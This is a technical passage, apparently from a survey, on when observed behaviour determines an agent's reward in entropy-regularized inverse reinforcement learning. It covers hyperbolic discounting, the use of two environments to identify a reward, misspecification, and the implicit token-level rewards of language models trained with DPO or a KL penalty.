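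Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. The agent can instead go home, for a reward of 0, either before buying or before exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. After buying, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

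An agent can deal with this conflict in at least three ways:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees its change of mind and goes home without buying.

Skalse and Abate model random choice by applying the softmax rule to each agent's action values. These values include no entropy bonus, so the agents resemble the Boltzmann-rational agents from earlier. At λ = 1, the naive agent buys the membership with probability 0.73 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.27. An observer therefore has to know which kind of agent they are watching.

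Part of the original argument still works. The policy determines the action values in each state up to an amount Φ(s) shared by all actions, and the observer can work backward from the end of the task to find rewards that produce any such set of values. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy identifies a naive agent's reward up to what they call naive potential shaping, and a sophisticated agent's reward up to sophisticated potential shaping. They require every episode to end within a fixed number of steps, partly because hyperbolically discounted rewards can otherwise add up to infinity. The problem remains open for resolute agents because their choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

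The altered shaping has no simple formula like γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). In the gym example, suppose we lower the value of the final state by 30 and keep all other action values the same:

| Reward for | Original | Equivalent for a naive agent | Equivalent for a sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
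| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent has a membership, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home. But at the start, the naive agent no longer plans to exercise, so its future looks worse by 2 and its reward for buying has to rise by 2. The sophisticated agent never expected to exercise, so its reward for buying stays the same. Ordinary shaping with γ = 0.5 would have made the same changes to the last two steps and left the reward for buying unchanged for any agent.

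The naive agent's behavior thus fits two different people. One wants the benefits of exercise but keeps putting it off, while the other likes buying memberships and gets nothing out of exercise. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8, the optimal policy is to exercise if the original rewards are correct, but to buy a membership and go home if the alternative rewards are. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward, in nearly any environment where episodes have a bounded length, another reward explains the agent's behavior equally well but leads to a different optimal policy. The exception is when γ equals the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one.

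### Whether people choose this way

All these results assume that the observer knows the agent's choice rule. Rolland and colleagues concede that humans do not follow the entropy-regularized model, and leave open whether a different penalty would describe them better. In their earlier work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate argue that any simple model of human choice will be wrong to some extent, because building a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

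Allowing other penalties makes the model more flexible, but we can't determine from the policy which penalty is right. If an agent chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, the gap between their values is 1.39 with an entropy bonus, 1.12 with the square-root penalty and 0.6 with the squared norm. In all three cases, the action chosen more often has the higher value. This is true for any penalty that sums the same strictly convex function of each action's probability, provided the agent takes both actions.

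Learning the choice rule from the same behavior doesn't solve the problem. An agent that usually takes action a might prefer a and choose well, or prefer the alternative and choose badly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring the simplest combination of reward and choice rule still allows such degenerate explanations. But more realistic models can help. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and making the model more accurate reduced them.

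The effect of a small departure from softmax depends on how often the agent takes the actions involved. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between two actions by the softmax rule, except that 2% of the time it picks one at random. An observer who doesn't know about these slips would infer a gap of 0.98 between the actions' values when the true gap is 1. But a true gap of 5 would look like 4.1, and a gap of 10 like 4.6. When the gap is large, slips account for nearly all of the agent's bad choices, so how often it chooses badly depends more on its attention than on its reward.

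Such an agent can be almost perfectly soft-optimal. With a gap of 10, the slips reduce its total reward and entropy bonus by only 0.044, out of a possible 10. This follows from an identity in the 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. When the regularizer is entropy, the loss in a single choice equals λ times the average of log(π(a)/π*(a)), where π is the agent's policy and π* the optimal one. The average is over the actions the agent takes, so even a large error in a rare action's log-probability has little effect on the loss. Evidence that people earn nearly as much as a soft-optimal agent does would therefore not show that their rewards can be recovered from their choices.

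The theorem gives a useful approximation if the log-probabilities are accurate. Let V and Q be the soft values under the agent's true reward f, and suppose that λ log π(a|s) differs from Q(s,a) − V(s) by at most ε for every state and action. Setting v = V in the original formula gives a reward within ε of f everywhere. Since shaping doesn't affect comparisons between policies, an observer who doesn't know V can still calculate the difference in expected total reward between any two policies to within 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 2.

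## A changed, mistaken or second environment

The formula for compatible rewards contains a free function, v. An observer does not need to know v to compare policies in the environment where they watched the agent, but they do need to know it to predict what the agent would do in a different environment.

In the infinite-horizon two-state example, an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.5. Setting v(B) to 0 and v(A) to 0, 2 or 4 gives three of the rewards that fit this behavior. The table shows the probabilities with which the agent would stay in A and in B under each reward after the environment changes.

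| Environment | v(A) = 0 | v(A) = 2 | v(A) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.50 |
| γ = 0 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.595 and 0.731 | 0.351 and 0.881 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.918 and 0.264 | 0.965 and 0.126 |
| Switching from B fails half the time | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.824 and 0.604 | 0.842 and 0.702 |

With γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter. When v(A) = 2, the reward in A is 0.777 for staying and 0.391 for switching. The gap is 0.386, so the agent stays with probability 0.595. In B, the reward for staying is 1 higher than for switching, so the agent stays with probability 0.731.

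The column for v(A) = 0 never changes because its rewards are the pseudo-reward λ log π(a|s), and π is soft-optimal for that reward under any transition probabilities and discount factor. An observer who uses the pseudo-reward to predict behavior in a new environment will therefore always predict the old policy.

The predictions differ because a shaping term in one environment is usually not a shaping term in another. Two compatible rewards differ by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). Suppose the new environment has transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃, and write Ẽ for averages over its next states. The two rewards predict the same behavior there only if some function Ψ satisfies

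γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = γ̃Ẽ[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s) for every state and action.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) expresses the problem in this way, although its printed equation swaps s and s'. A constant Φ always works, with Ψ = Φ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ̃). If Φ is not constant, the 2|S| values of Φ and Ψ must satisfy |S||A| equations, which is often impossible. If γ̃ = 0, for example, the right-hand side is the same for all actions, so every action in a state must lead to the same average Φ. In the two-state example, this requires Φ(A) = Φ(B).

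### Learning from two environments

The same fact helps an observer who can watch behavior in both environments. They might study two agents with the same reward, or one agent before and after a change. Let π̃ and ṽ be the policy and soft value function in the second environment. The formula for compatible rewards applies to each, so

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')].

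Rearranging puts the known quantities on the left:

λ log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = ṽ(s) − v(s) + γE[v(s')] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')].

This is a system of linear equations in v and ṽ. (Equation 9 in the paper by Cao and colleagues has v in place of ṽ in the last expectation, and the next equation repeats the slip. Their argument is correct once the tilde is restored.)

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

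w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

has no solutions in which both w and w̃ vary between states. Their Theorem 2 states that if two environments are value-distinguishing, the two policies determine the common reward up to a constant, provided that any reward fits both. To see why, take two solutions of the system for v and ṽ. Their differences, w and w̃, satisfy the equation above, so at least one of them is constant. Rolland and colleagues add that the other must then be constant too. Hence v can change only by a constant c, which adds (1 − γ)c to every reward.

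In the two-state example, suppose the true rewards are those for v(A) = 2, and a second agent has the same rewards but γ̃ = 0. It stays with probability 0.595 in A and 0.731 in B. The four equations are

- staying in A: −0.223 + 0.5v(A) = −0.519 + ṽ(A),
- switching from A to B: −1.609 + v(A) − 0.5v(B) = −0.905 + ṽ(A),
- staying in B: −0.693 + 0.5v(B) = −0.313 + ṽ(B),
- switching from B to A: −0.693 + v(B) − 0.5v(A) = −1.313 + ṽ(B).

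Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates ṽ(A) and gives 1.386 − 0.5(v(A) − v(B)) = 0.386, so v(A) − v(B) = 2. Subtracting the fourth from the third gives 0.5(v(A) − v(B)) = 1, the same result. The observer now knows all four rewards up to a common constant.

Comparing the two answers tests the model. A single policy in an infinite-horizon problem always fits some reward, but two policies may not fit the same one. For value-distinguishing environments, the system has |S||A| equations but determines only 2|S| − 1 numbers, so the remaining equations serve as checks. There is one check in the two-state example and 31 with 10 states and 5 actions. If the checks fail, the agents have different rewards, or the observer is wrong about how they choose or about their environments.

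The second environment could instead have different transition probabilities. If the only change is that switching from B fails half the time, the two environments are also value-distinguishing.

However, changing the transition probabilities can also change f(s,a) if the underlying reward depends on the next state. In the earlier bus example, the commuter's average reward depends on how often the bus is late. Theorem 2 doesn't apply then because it assumes the same f in both environments. Using a second discount factor avoids this problem, though it may be harder to find two people who differ in patience but have the same tastes.

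### A rank test

Rolland and colleagues replace the value-distinguishing condition with an equivalent one that a computer can check directly. Write T_a and T̃_a for the matrices of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

(I − γT_a, I − γ̃T̃_a)

and stack the blocks for all actions. The result has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. Its rank can't exceed 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank equals 2|S| − 1. In the two-state example, the matrix is 4 by 4 and has rank 3. Each further environment adds |S| columns and |S||A| rows, and the required rank goes up by |S|.

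(The paper's Algorithm 1 for recovering the reward needs two corrections. It gives the terms in v the wrong sign, and it inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the test succeeds. Fixing the value of one state solves the second problem.)

The test can be misleading if the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities. Small random errors tend to raise a matrix's rank, so an estimated matrix may pass when the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which is zero exactly when the rank is too low. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, it's enough for that singular value to exceed

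ε√(2|A|) max(γ, γ̃).

With 5 actions, ε = 0.01 and a larger discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 0.03.

Cao and colleagues note that the same singular value, relative to the largest one, indicates how sensitive the answer is to estimation errors. In the two-state example, solving for v(A) − v(B) involves dividing by γ − γ̃, which is 0.5 if the discount factors are 0.5 and 0, but 0.01 if they are 0.5 and 0.49. In the latter case, the two agents behave almost identically, and small errors in their estimated probabilities can easily outweigh the difference the observer needs to measure.

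### When two discount factors are not enough

Observing two agents with different discount factors sometimes reveals no more about the reward than observing one. If actions don't affect transitions, every action in a state has the same future value, so both agents choose by immediate reward alone and have the same policy. Rewards in different states still can't be compared.

For agents with the same transition probabilities and different discount factors, Rolland and colleagues reduce the rank test to a simpler one. Stack the matrices T_{a₁} − T_a for every other action a. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this stack has rank |S| − 1. To see where this comes from, rewrite the value-distinguishing equation for a common T as

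w(s) − w̃(s) = E_a[γw(s') − γ̃w̃(s')],

where E_a is the average over the next states that follow a. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γw − γ̃w̃ must have the same average after every action. If only constant functions have this property, w and w̃ are constant as well.

In deterministic environments, the observer can check whether two discount factors are enough by drawing links between states. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the agent can move to either in one step. Two factors are enough when chains of links connect all the states. The test comes from work on a different problem, recovering a state-only reward from a single policy. Cao and colleagues adapted it from conditions that Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2018, and Rolland and colleagues observe that the same condition underlies both problems.

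The earlier three-state example fails the test. The agent has a choice only in A, where it can go to B or C. This links B and C, but nothing links either of them to A. Counting gives the same result. Each agent has only one choice, so two agents give two log-ratios, but the four rewards have three differences to determine. A third discount factor gives the missing log-ratio.

A random example from Rolland and colleagues shows that two discount factors can fail even when actions matter in every state. It has three states and two actions, with these probabilities for the next state:

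| Current state | After action 1 | After action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

In each state, the actions shift probability between states 1 and 2 but don't change the chance of moving to state 3. The two-agent matrix has rank 4 instead of the required 5. With three different discount factors, the matrix has the maximum rank of 8, so a third agent again resolves the ambiguity.

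Cao and colleagues show that in linear-quadratic problems, the optimal policies under two discount factors determine a quadratic reward up to a constant. This holds as long as the action affects the next state. In the earlier example with s' = s + a + noise and γ = 0.9, the agent's average action corrects half of any deviation from the target. If its reward is −0.153s² − 0.25a², an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.5 would correct 32%, and the variance of its actions would be 1.37λ instead of λ. Up to a constant, this reward is the only quadratic one that fits both agents.

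### Numerical experiments

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a second discount factor in a simulated environment with 10 states, 5 actions and λ = 1. They generated the true rewards and transition probabilities at random and calculated the exact soft-optimal policies. They then searched numerically for a reward and value function that would reproduce the observed action probabilities. They ran the search from six random initializations, with 2,000 optimization steps each.

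Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, the search reproduced the probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but the rewards it found didn't match the true ones. When the researchers added the policy for γ = 0.25, the search consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant. The remaining errors in the rewards were on the order of 0.1, about a tenth as large as before, and the researchers attribute them to the optimization method. The errors in the probabilities rose to around 0.001. A reward can therefore reproduce one policy more accurately than another reward does and still be further from the true reward.

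Rolland and colleagues point out that this experiment didn't check the value-distinguishing condition. They ran a similar experiment with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank reached its maximum of 35 for all 100 random seeds. A random environment is an easy case, because its actions have unrelated effects and there are 90 equations to determine 35 numbers.

They also used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent could move up, down, left or right. With probability α, the agent moved to a random neighboring cell regardless of its choice. The reward depended on the cell and the direction of movement, with penalties of 30 for right, 20 for down, 10 for left and 0 for up. Observing the agent at both α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Keeping α fixed and changing the discount factor also worked.

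### Predictions that do not need the full reward

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the observer studies. Suppose a commuter's state includes the weather, which changes according to its own probabilities. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the commuter's behavior, because nothing they do affects how often it rains. The same is true in a city with a different climate or for a commuter with a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like this exogenous and prove that if a state includes one, no number of observed agents can determine the reward up to a single constant.

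This ambiguity also does not affect predictions of how the commuter would act in another climate. Rolland and colleagues show that behavior in two environments is enough to predict behavior in a third exactly when every change to the reward that is a shaping term in both is also one in the third. Watching an agent in the third environment would then not narrow down the reward any further. Equivalently, the rank of the matrix for all three environments must be |S| higher than the rank of the matrix for the first two.

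Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider the more demanding goal of making predictions that hold for new transition probabilities and safety constraints in general. They show that this requires knowing the reward up to a constant. An observer interested in one particular new environment may need to know much less about the reward.

Rolland and colleagues tested their condition by adding wind to the grid. At each step, the wind pushed the agent one extra cell in one of four directions, chosen at random, so there were 400 states. Each observed agent faced a different distribution of wind directions. Adding agents narrowed down the reward until there were four. More than four did not narrow it further. The reward was still ambiguous, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

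Another experiment used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state was the firm's capital and its randomly changing productivity, each with 20 possible levels. The researchers observed optimal behavior in two environments, where the productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward up to a constant. Even so, the condition for prediction held in a third environment, where the standard deviation was 0.6.

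They could determine the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. No combination of these is the same for every state and action, so the assumption also determined the constant. As with other restrictions on the reward, the result depends on the analyst having chosen the right quantities.

### Assuming the wrong environment

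The value-distinguishing condition also describes what happens when an observer is wrong about the environment. Suppose the agent's true environment has transition probabilities T and discount factor γ, but the observer assumes T̂ and γ̂. Writing Ê for averages under T̂, the observer concludes that the reward has the form

λ log π(a|s) + w(s) − γ̂Ê[w(s')]

for some function w. The true reward is λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]. It belongs to the observer's set only if

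w(s) − γ̂Ê[w(s')] = V(s) − γE[V(s')] for every state and action.

If the true and assumed environments are value-distinguishing, this is impossible unless V is constant. So if V is not constant, the observer has excluded the true reward before choosing a normalization. By the same argument, the only rewards in the observer's set for which π is soft-optimal in the true environment are the pseudo-reward and its shifts by a constant. The pseudo-reward therefore still ranks policies correctly in the true environment, since an observer can compute it without knowing T or γ.

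Other rewards in the set can be badly wrong. Suppose the true rewards in the two-state example are those for v(A) = 2, and the observer knows that staying pays 0.777 in A and −0.693 in B. The formula for compatible rewards then determines the other two rewards, which depend on the discount factor that the observer assumes:

| Assumed γ | Reward for switching from A to B | Reward for switching from B to A | Probability of staying in A | Probability of staying in B |
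|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.391 | −1.693 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.891 | −2.193 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 8.391 | −9.693 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The last two columns show how an agent with the recovered rewards would behave in the true environment, where γ = 0.5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 overestimates how much the observed agent values future rewards. The observer then has to infer a very large reward for leaving A to explain why the agent still leaves a fifth of the time. An agent trained on that reward would leave A almost immediately.

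For mistaken transition probabilities, a formula from Adamczyk and colleagues gives the size of the error. They wanted to reuse a policy learned in a safe environment, so they worked out how the reward must change for the same policy and soft value function to remain optimal under new transition probabilities. The answer is to add

γE[V(s')] − γÊ[V(s')].

An observer who used the correct V but the wrong transition probabilities would make exactly this error. Estimated probabilities are almost always slightly wrong, but the resulting error is small if V doesn't vary too much. For example, if V varies by at most 10 between states, γ = 0.9, and the estimates put at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the error in each reward is at most 0.09.

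Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They call a model of behavior robust to a mistake if the mistake can never lead the observer to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. They prove that the soft-optimal model is not robust to any error in the transition probabilities, or to any error in the discount factor when actions affect transitions in at least one state. This holds whether the observer then uses the reward in the true environment, the assumed one or any other. A wrong λ, by contrast, only rescales the recovered reward, because scaling f and λ by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged.

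They find the same problem when the observer has made no mistake but wants to use the reward in a new environment. Their measure of distance between rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are opposite. For any policy, and for any change in the transition probabilities or (if actions affect transitions) the discount factor, some pairs of compatible rewards have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment. Let φ be a change to the reward that affects behavior in the new environment but not in the old one. If f fits the observed policy, so do f + kφ and f − kφ for any number k. When k is large enough, kφ outweighs f, and the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

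Their theorem on transition probabilities covers every change because their rewards can depend on the next state. If rewards have the form f(s,a), all compatible rewards still predict the same behavior after some changes, for instance when actions do not affect transitions either before or after the change.

These are worst-case results, and they rely on rewards of unlimited size. Suppose γ changes from 0.5 to 0.49. The old shaping term equals a new one plus a remainder:

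0.5E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = (0.49E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + 0.01E[Φ(s')].

Only the remainder affects behavior. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −2 and 2, two compatible rewards differ by at most 4. By the earlier bound on soft values, Φ is then at most 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, and the remainder is at most 0.08 per step. An observer who knows even rough limits on the rewards can therefore make useful predictions after a small change in the environment. The same limits help less when γ is close to 1, because at γ = 0.99, Φ could be as large as 400.

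## Language models trained toward a reference model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it first to predict existing text and then use reinforcement learning to make it produce responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. To keep the model from changing too much, they subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy saved before the reinforcement learning began. A model that fully maximizes this objective is a soft-optimal agent, so the finite-horizon theorem describes every reward that could explain its choices.

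### From entropy to relative entropy

The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. The next state s' is s with a appended, so transitions are deterministic and the observer knows them exactly. A response ends with a special token or at a length limit, and rewards are usually not discounted.

The penalty is β times the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the model π and the reference model π_ref:

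KL = Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

Relative entropy is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Subtracting it from the expected reward for the next token gives

E[r(s,a)] − βKL = E[r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)] + βH(π(·|s)).

This is the usual entropy-regularized objective with temperature β and reward r + β log π_ref. The finite-horizon formula for compatible rewards therefore becomes

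r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s) − v(s'),

where v is zero at the end of a response and can be any function of the text before that. If the reference model already favored a token, it takes less reward to explain why the trained model often chooses it. Both models must give every token a positive probability. Softmax outputs do so, but sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens do not.

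### Totals and token rewards

Adding up the formula over a response y to a prompt x cancels all the intermediate values:

total reward = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + v(x).

An observer who knows both models and β can thus calculate the difference in total reward between any two responses to the same prompt. This is trajectory equivalence, with each prompt as a separate starting state. The observer can't compare rewards for responses to different prompts, because v(x) is unknown.

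The observer also can't tell how a total is divided among the tokens. As in other deterministic environments, any change d(s,a) to the token rewards that leaves the total for every complete response the same is a shaping term. The potential is especially simple here. There is only one way to arrive at a given text from the prompt, so we can define Φ(s) as the sum of d over the tokens written so far. Writing one more token adds d(s,a) to this sum, so

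d(s,a) = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential is zero at the end of every response because d sums to zero over the whole response. If d instead sums to c(x) for every response to a prompt x, the potential still ends at zero if it starts at Φ(x) = −c(x).

The last state contains the whole response, so a reward for the last step can depend on everything that came before, unlike in many other deterministic environments, where different paths lead to the same state. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, note that one can always put all the reward on the last token. They also point out that the model never visits the same state twice. It therefore never faces the same state with a different number of steps left, so assuming that the reward stays constant over time doesn't help.

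For example, suppose a model ends a film review with two tokens, "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad". The reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The total reward is 2 for "very good", 1 for "not bad" and 0 for the other two responses. The table shows the trained model's probabilities and three sets of token rewards that fit them:

| Token | Probability | All reward on the last token | Log-ratio (v = 0) | Another division |
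|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.326 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.307 | 0 | −0.487 | 3 |
| "good" after "very" | 0.881 | 2 | 0.566 | 2 |
| "bad" after "very" | 0.119 | 0 | −1.434 | 0 |
| "good" after "not" | 0.269 | 0 | −0.620 | −3 |
| "bad" after "not" | 0.731 | 1 | 0.380 | −2 |

The log-ratios give every response a total that is lower than the original by v(x) = 1.108. In the last column, "not" has a much higher reward than "very", even though the model writes "very" more than twice as often.

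When two tokens both end the response after the same text, the model's probabilities do determine the difference between their rewards. After "very", for example, "good" earns 2 more than "bad" in every column. The log-ratio, r(s,a) + v(s') − v(s), is also the same however we divide the reward, and it measures how much the token improves the response's prospects.

### Training on preferences

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for total reward to train language models without a separate reward model. They treated a whole response as one action and assumed that people choose between two responses by the softmax rule. Such choices depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so v(x) cancels. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model until its log-ratios predict people's choices.

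They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each class of equivalent rewards contains one equal to β log(π/π_ref), the one with v(x) = 0. Their formula also implies the converse, that rewards with the same optimal policy are equivalent. This is the one-step case of the theorem that Cao and colleagues proved for general environments in 2021.

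A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the token-level formula and extended the definition of equivalence to potential-based shaping. They also examined whether the log-ratios could locate mistakes. In a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters identified the tokens that contained the errors. The evidence is limited to a few examples. It fits the interpretation of log-ratios as changes in a response's prospects, but doesn't show that the reward itself is located at those tokens.

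The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the model was soft-optimal for summary quality. A soft-optimal model's most probable response is the one with the highest r + β log π_ref. Searching for more probable summaries with five candidates at a time raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Wider searches made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

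### Models trained to predict text

Some researchers read rewards from a language model without comparing it to a reference model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities by softmax, as soft action values. With V(s) as their log-sum-exp, the reward is

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'),

where α is the temperature. This "endogenous reward" is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term.

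Training on prediction accuracy alone can't determine that shaping term, because adding the same number to all the logits in a state changes V(s) but not the probabilities. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes the reward obtained from the logits as the unique reward of smallest norm that fits the data. Choosing the smallest reward is a normalization, like the least-squares choice in econometrics, and doesn't show that this reward is what the writers of the text cared about.

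Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward can't be recovered and use theirs mainly to compare responses to the same prompt, where the arbitrary term cancels. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached these accuracies:

| Method | Average | Math | Code | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
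| Asking the same model whether a response is correct | 64.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Best separately trained reward model, by average | 70.1% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 46.6% |

The high average comes mostly from chat and safety questions. The developers had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so its results are weak evidence about models trained only to predict text.

Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The theory suggests that the score rose because training concentrated probability on the responses that were already most likely. With α = 1 and a penalty of 0.01 relative to the original model π̂, the optimal policy is proportional to π̂^(1 + 1/0.01) = π̂^101, which puts nearly all the probability on those responses. This raises scores whenever the most likely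 answer is correct more often than a randomly sampled one, even if the writers of the training text were not optimizing anything.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations as an assumption of this approach. The assumption is more plausible for carefully selected answers than for general web text, which comes from many people with different goals and abilities. The DPO paper mentions a misconception that half of people believe. If a model trained on their writing states the misconception as often as the truth, the formula gives both statements the same reward. The problem can't be detected from the fit, because any model that gives every token a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

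Li and colleagues also prove that if the model's log-probabilities are within ε of a soft-optimal expert's for every token and context, its predicted preference probabilities are off by at most αHε/2, where H is the response length. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens, so it is uninformative for longer responses.

### Training that stops early

Reinforcement learning and DPO usually stop before the model is optimal. The log-ratios then give a reward for which the partly trained model would be optimal, and this reward may differ from the one used in training.

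Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. At the optimum, the first two have equal log-ratios. But if training adjusts each response's logit separately by gradient ascent, the first step changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The first response's logit therefore rises 50 times as much as the second's. An observer who assumed that training had finished would conclude that the first response had a higher reward than the second.

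*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token-level log-ratios during DPO training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their log-ratios moved closer to the final ranking as training progressed, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. How important a token appears therefore depends on when training stops.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, deliberately compare two stages of training. They fine-tuned four base models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 example responses and saved a copy halfway through. They then used

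log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

as a reward for each token in further training. On four instruction-following tests, the resulting models consistently did better than the fine-tuned ones.

The justification given for using log π_final is that it is a shaped version of the reward for which the final model is soft-optimal. This argument doesn't cover subtracting log π_half, which generally isn't a shaping term. With the subtraction, a token whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70 gets a reward of 0.15, while one that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 gets 0.69. The reward therefore measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed, which can include memorized phrases as well as better answers.

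With this reward and a penalty of β = 1 relative to the half-trained model, the optimal policy would be the final model. A weaker penalty would exaggerate the changes from the half-trained model to the final one. The method can therefore work if those changes were improvements, even if neither model is soft-optimal for the quality of its answers.

### Judging individual responses and wordings

Other methods train the log-ratio to predict whether a response is correct, then use its token-level terms as rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that these methods train on labels for complete responses but then score incomplete ones. If the model is soft-optimal and all the reward comes at the end, β times the sum of log-ratios up to a given token equals the soft value at that point minus v(x). This equality may not hold if the model only roughly fits the final labels.

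Labels for single responses create a further problem, because v(x) no longer cancels as it does in a comparison. If every response to an easy prompt is correct, the labels favor a high log-ratio for all of them. But π can't make every response more likely than π_ref does, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratios with reward models that have a separate output for the score. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log-ratios were less accurate than the other reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. A model that was soft-optimal for a reward based only on meaning would have equal log-ratios for two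 responses with the same meaning. The training instead made the log-ratios depend partly on wording.

In a separate test, a model had to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log-ratios identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route. This is compatible with soft-optimality because raising a response's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁷ gives it a log-ratio of 6.9, but the model will still almost never write it.

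Such small probabilities distort direct comparisons between models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) interprets the difference in log-probability between the Llama and Gemma base models as a relative reward, although neither model was trained toward the other. Some of the largest differences came from "junk" tokens that neither model would use, so the researchers multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. This makes the comparison more informative about likely words, but the weighted scores are no longer a reward for which one model is optimal relative to the other.

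### Conversations

In a conversation, the user's replies make the transitions random. If the model can't influence whether a reply is friendly or hostile, we can't tell from the model's choices which of the two resulting conversations has the higher reward, as with the late bus in the earlier example.

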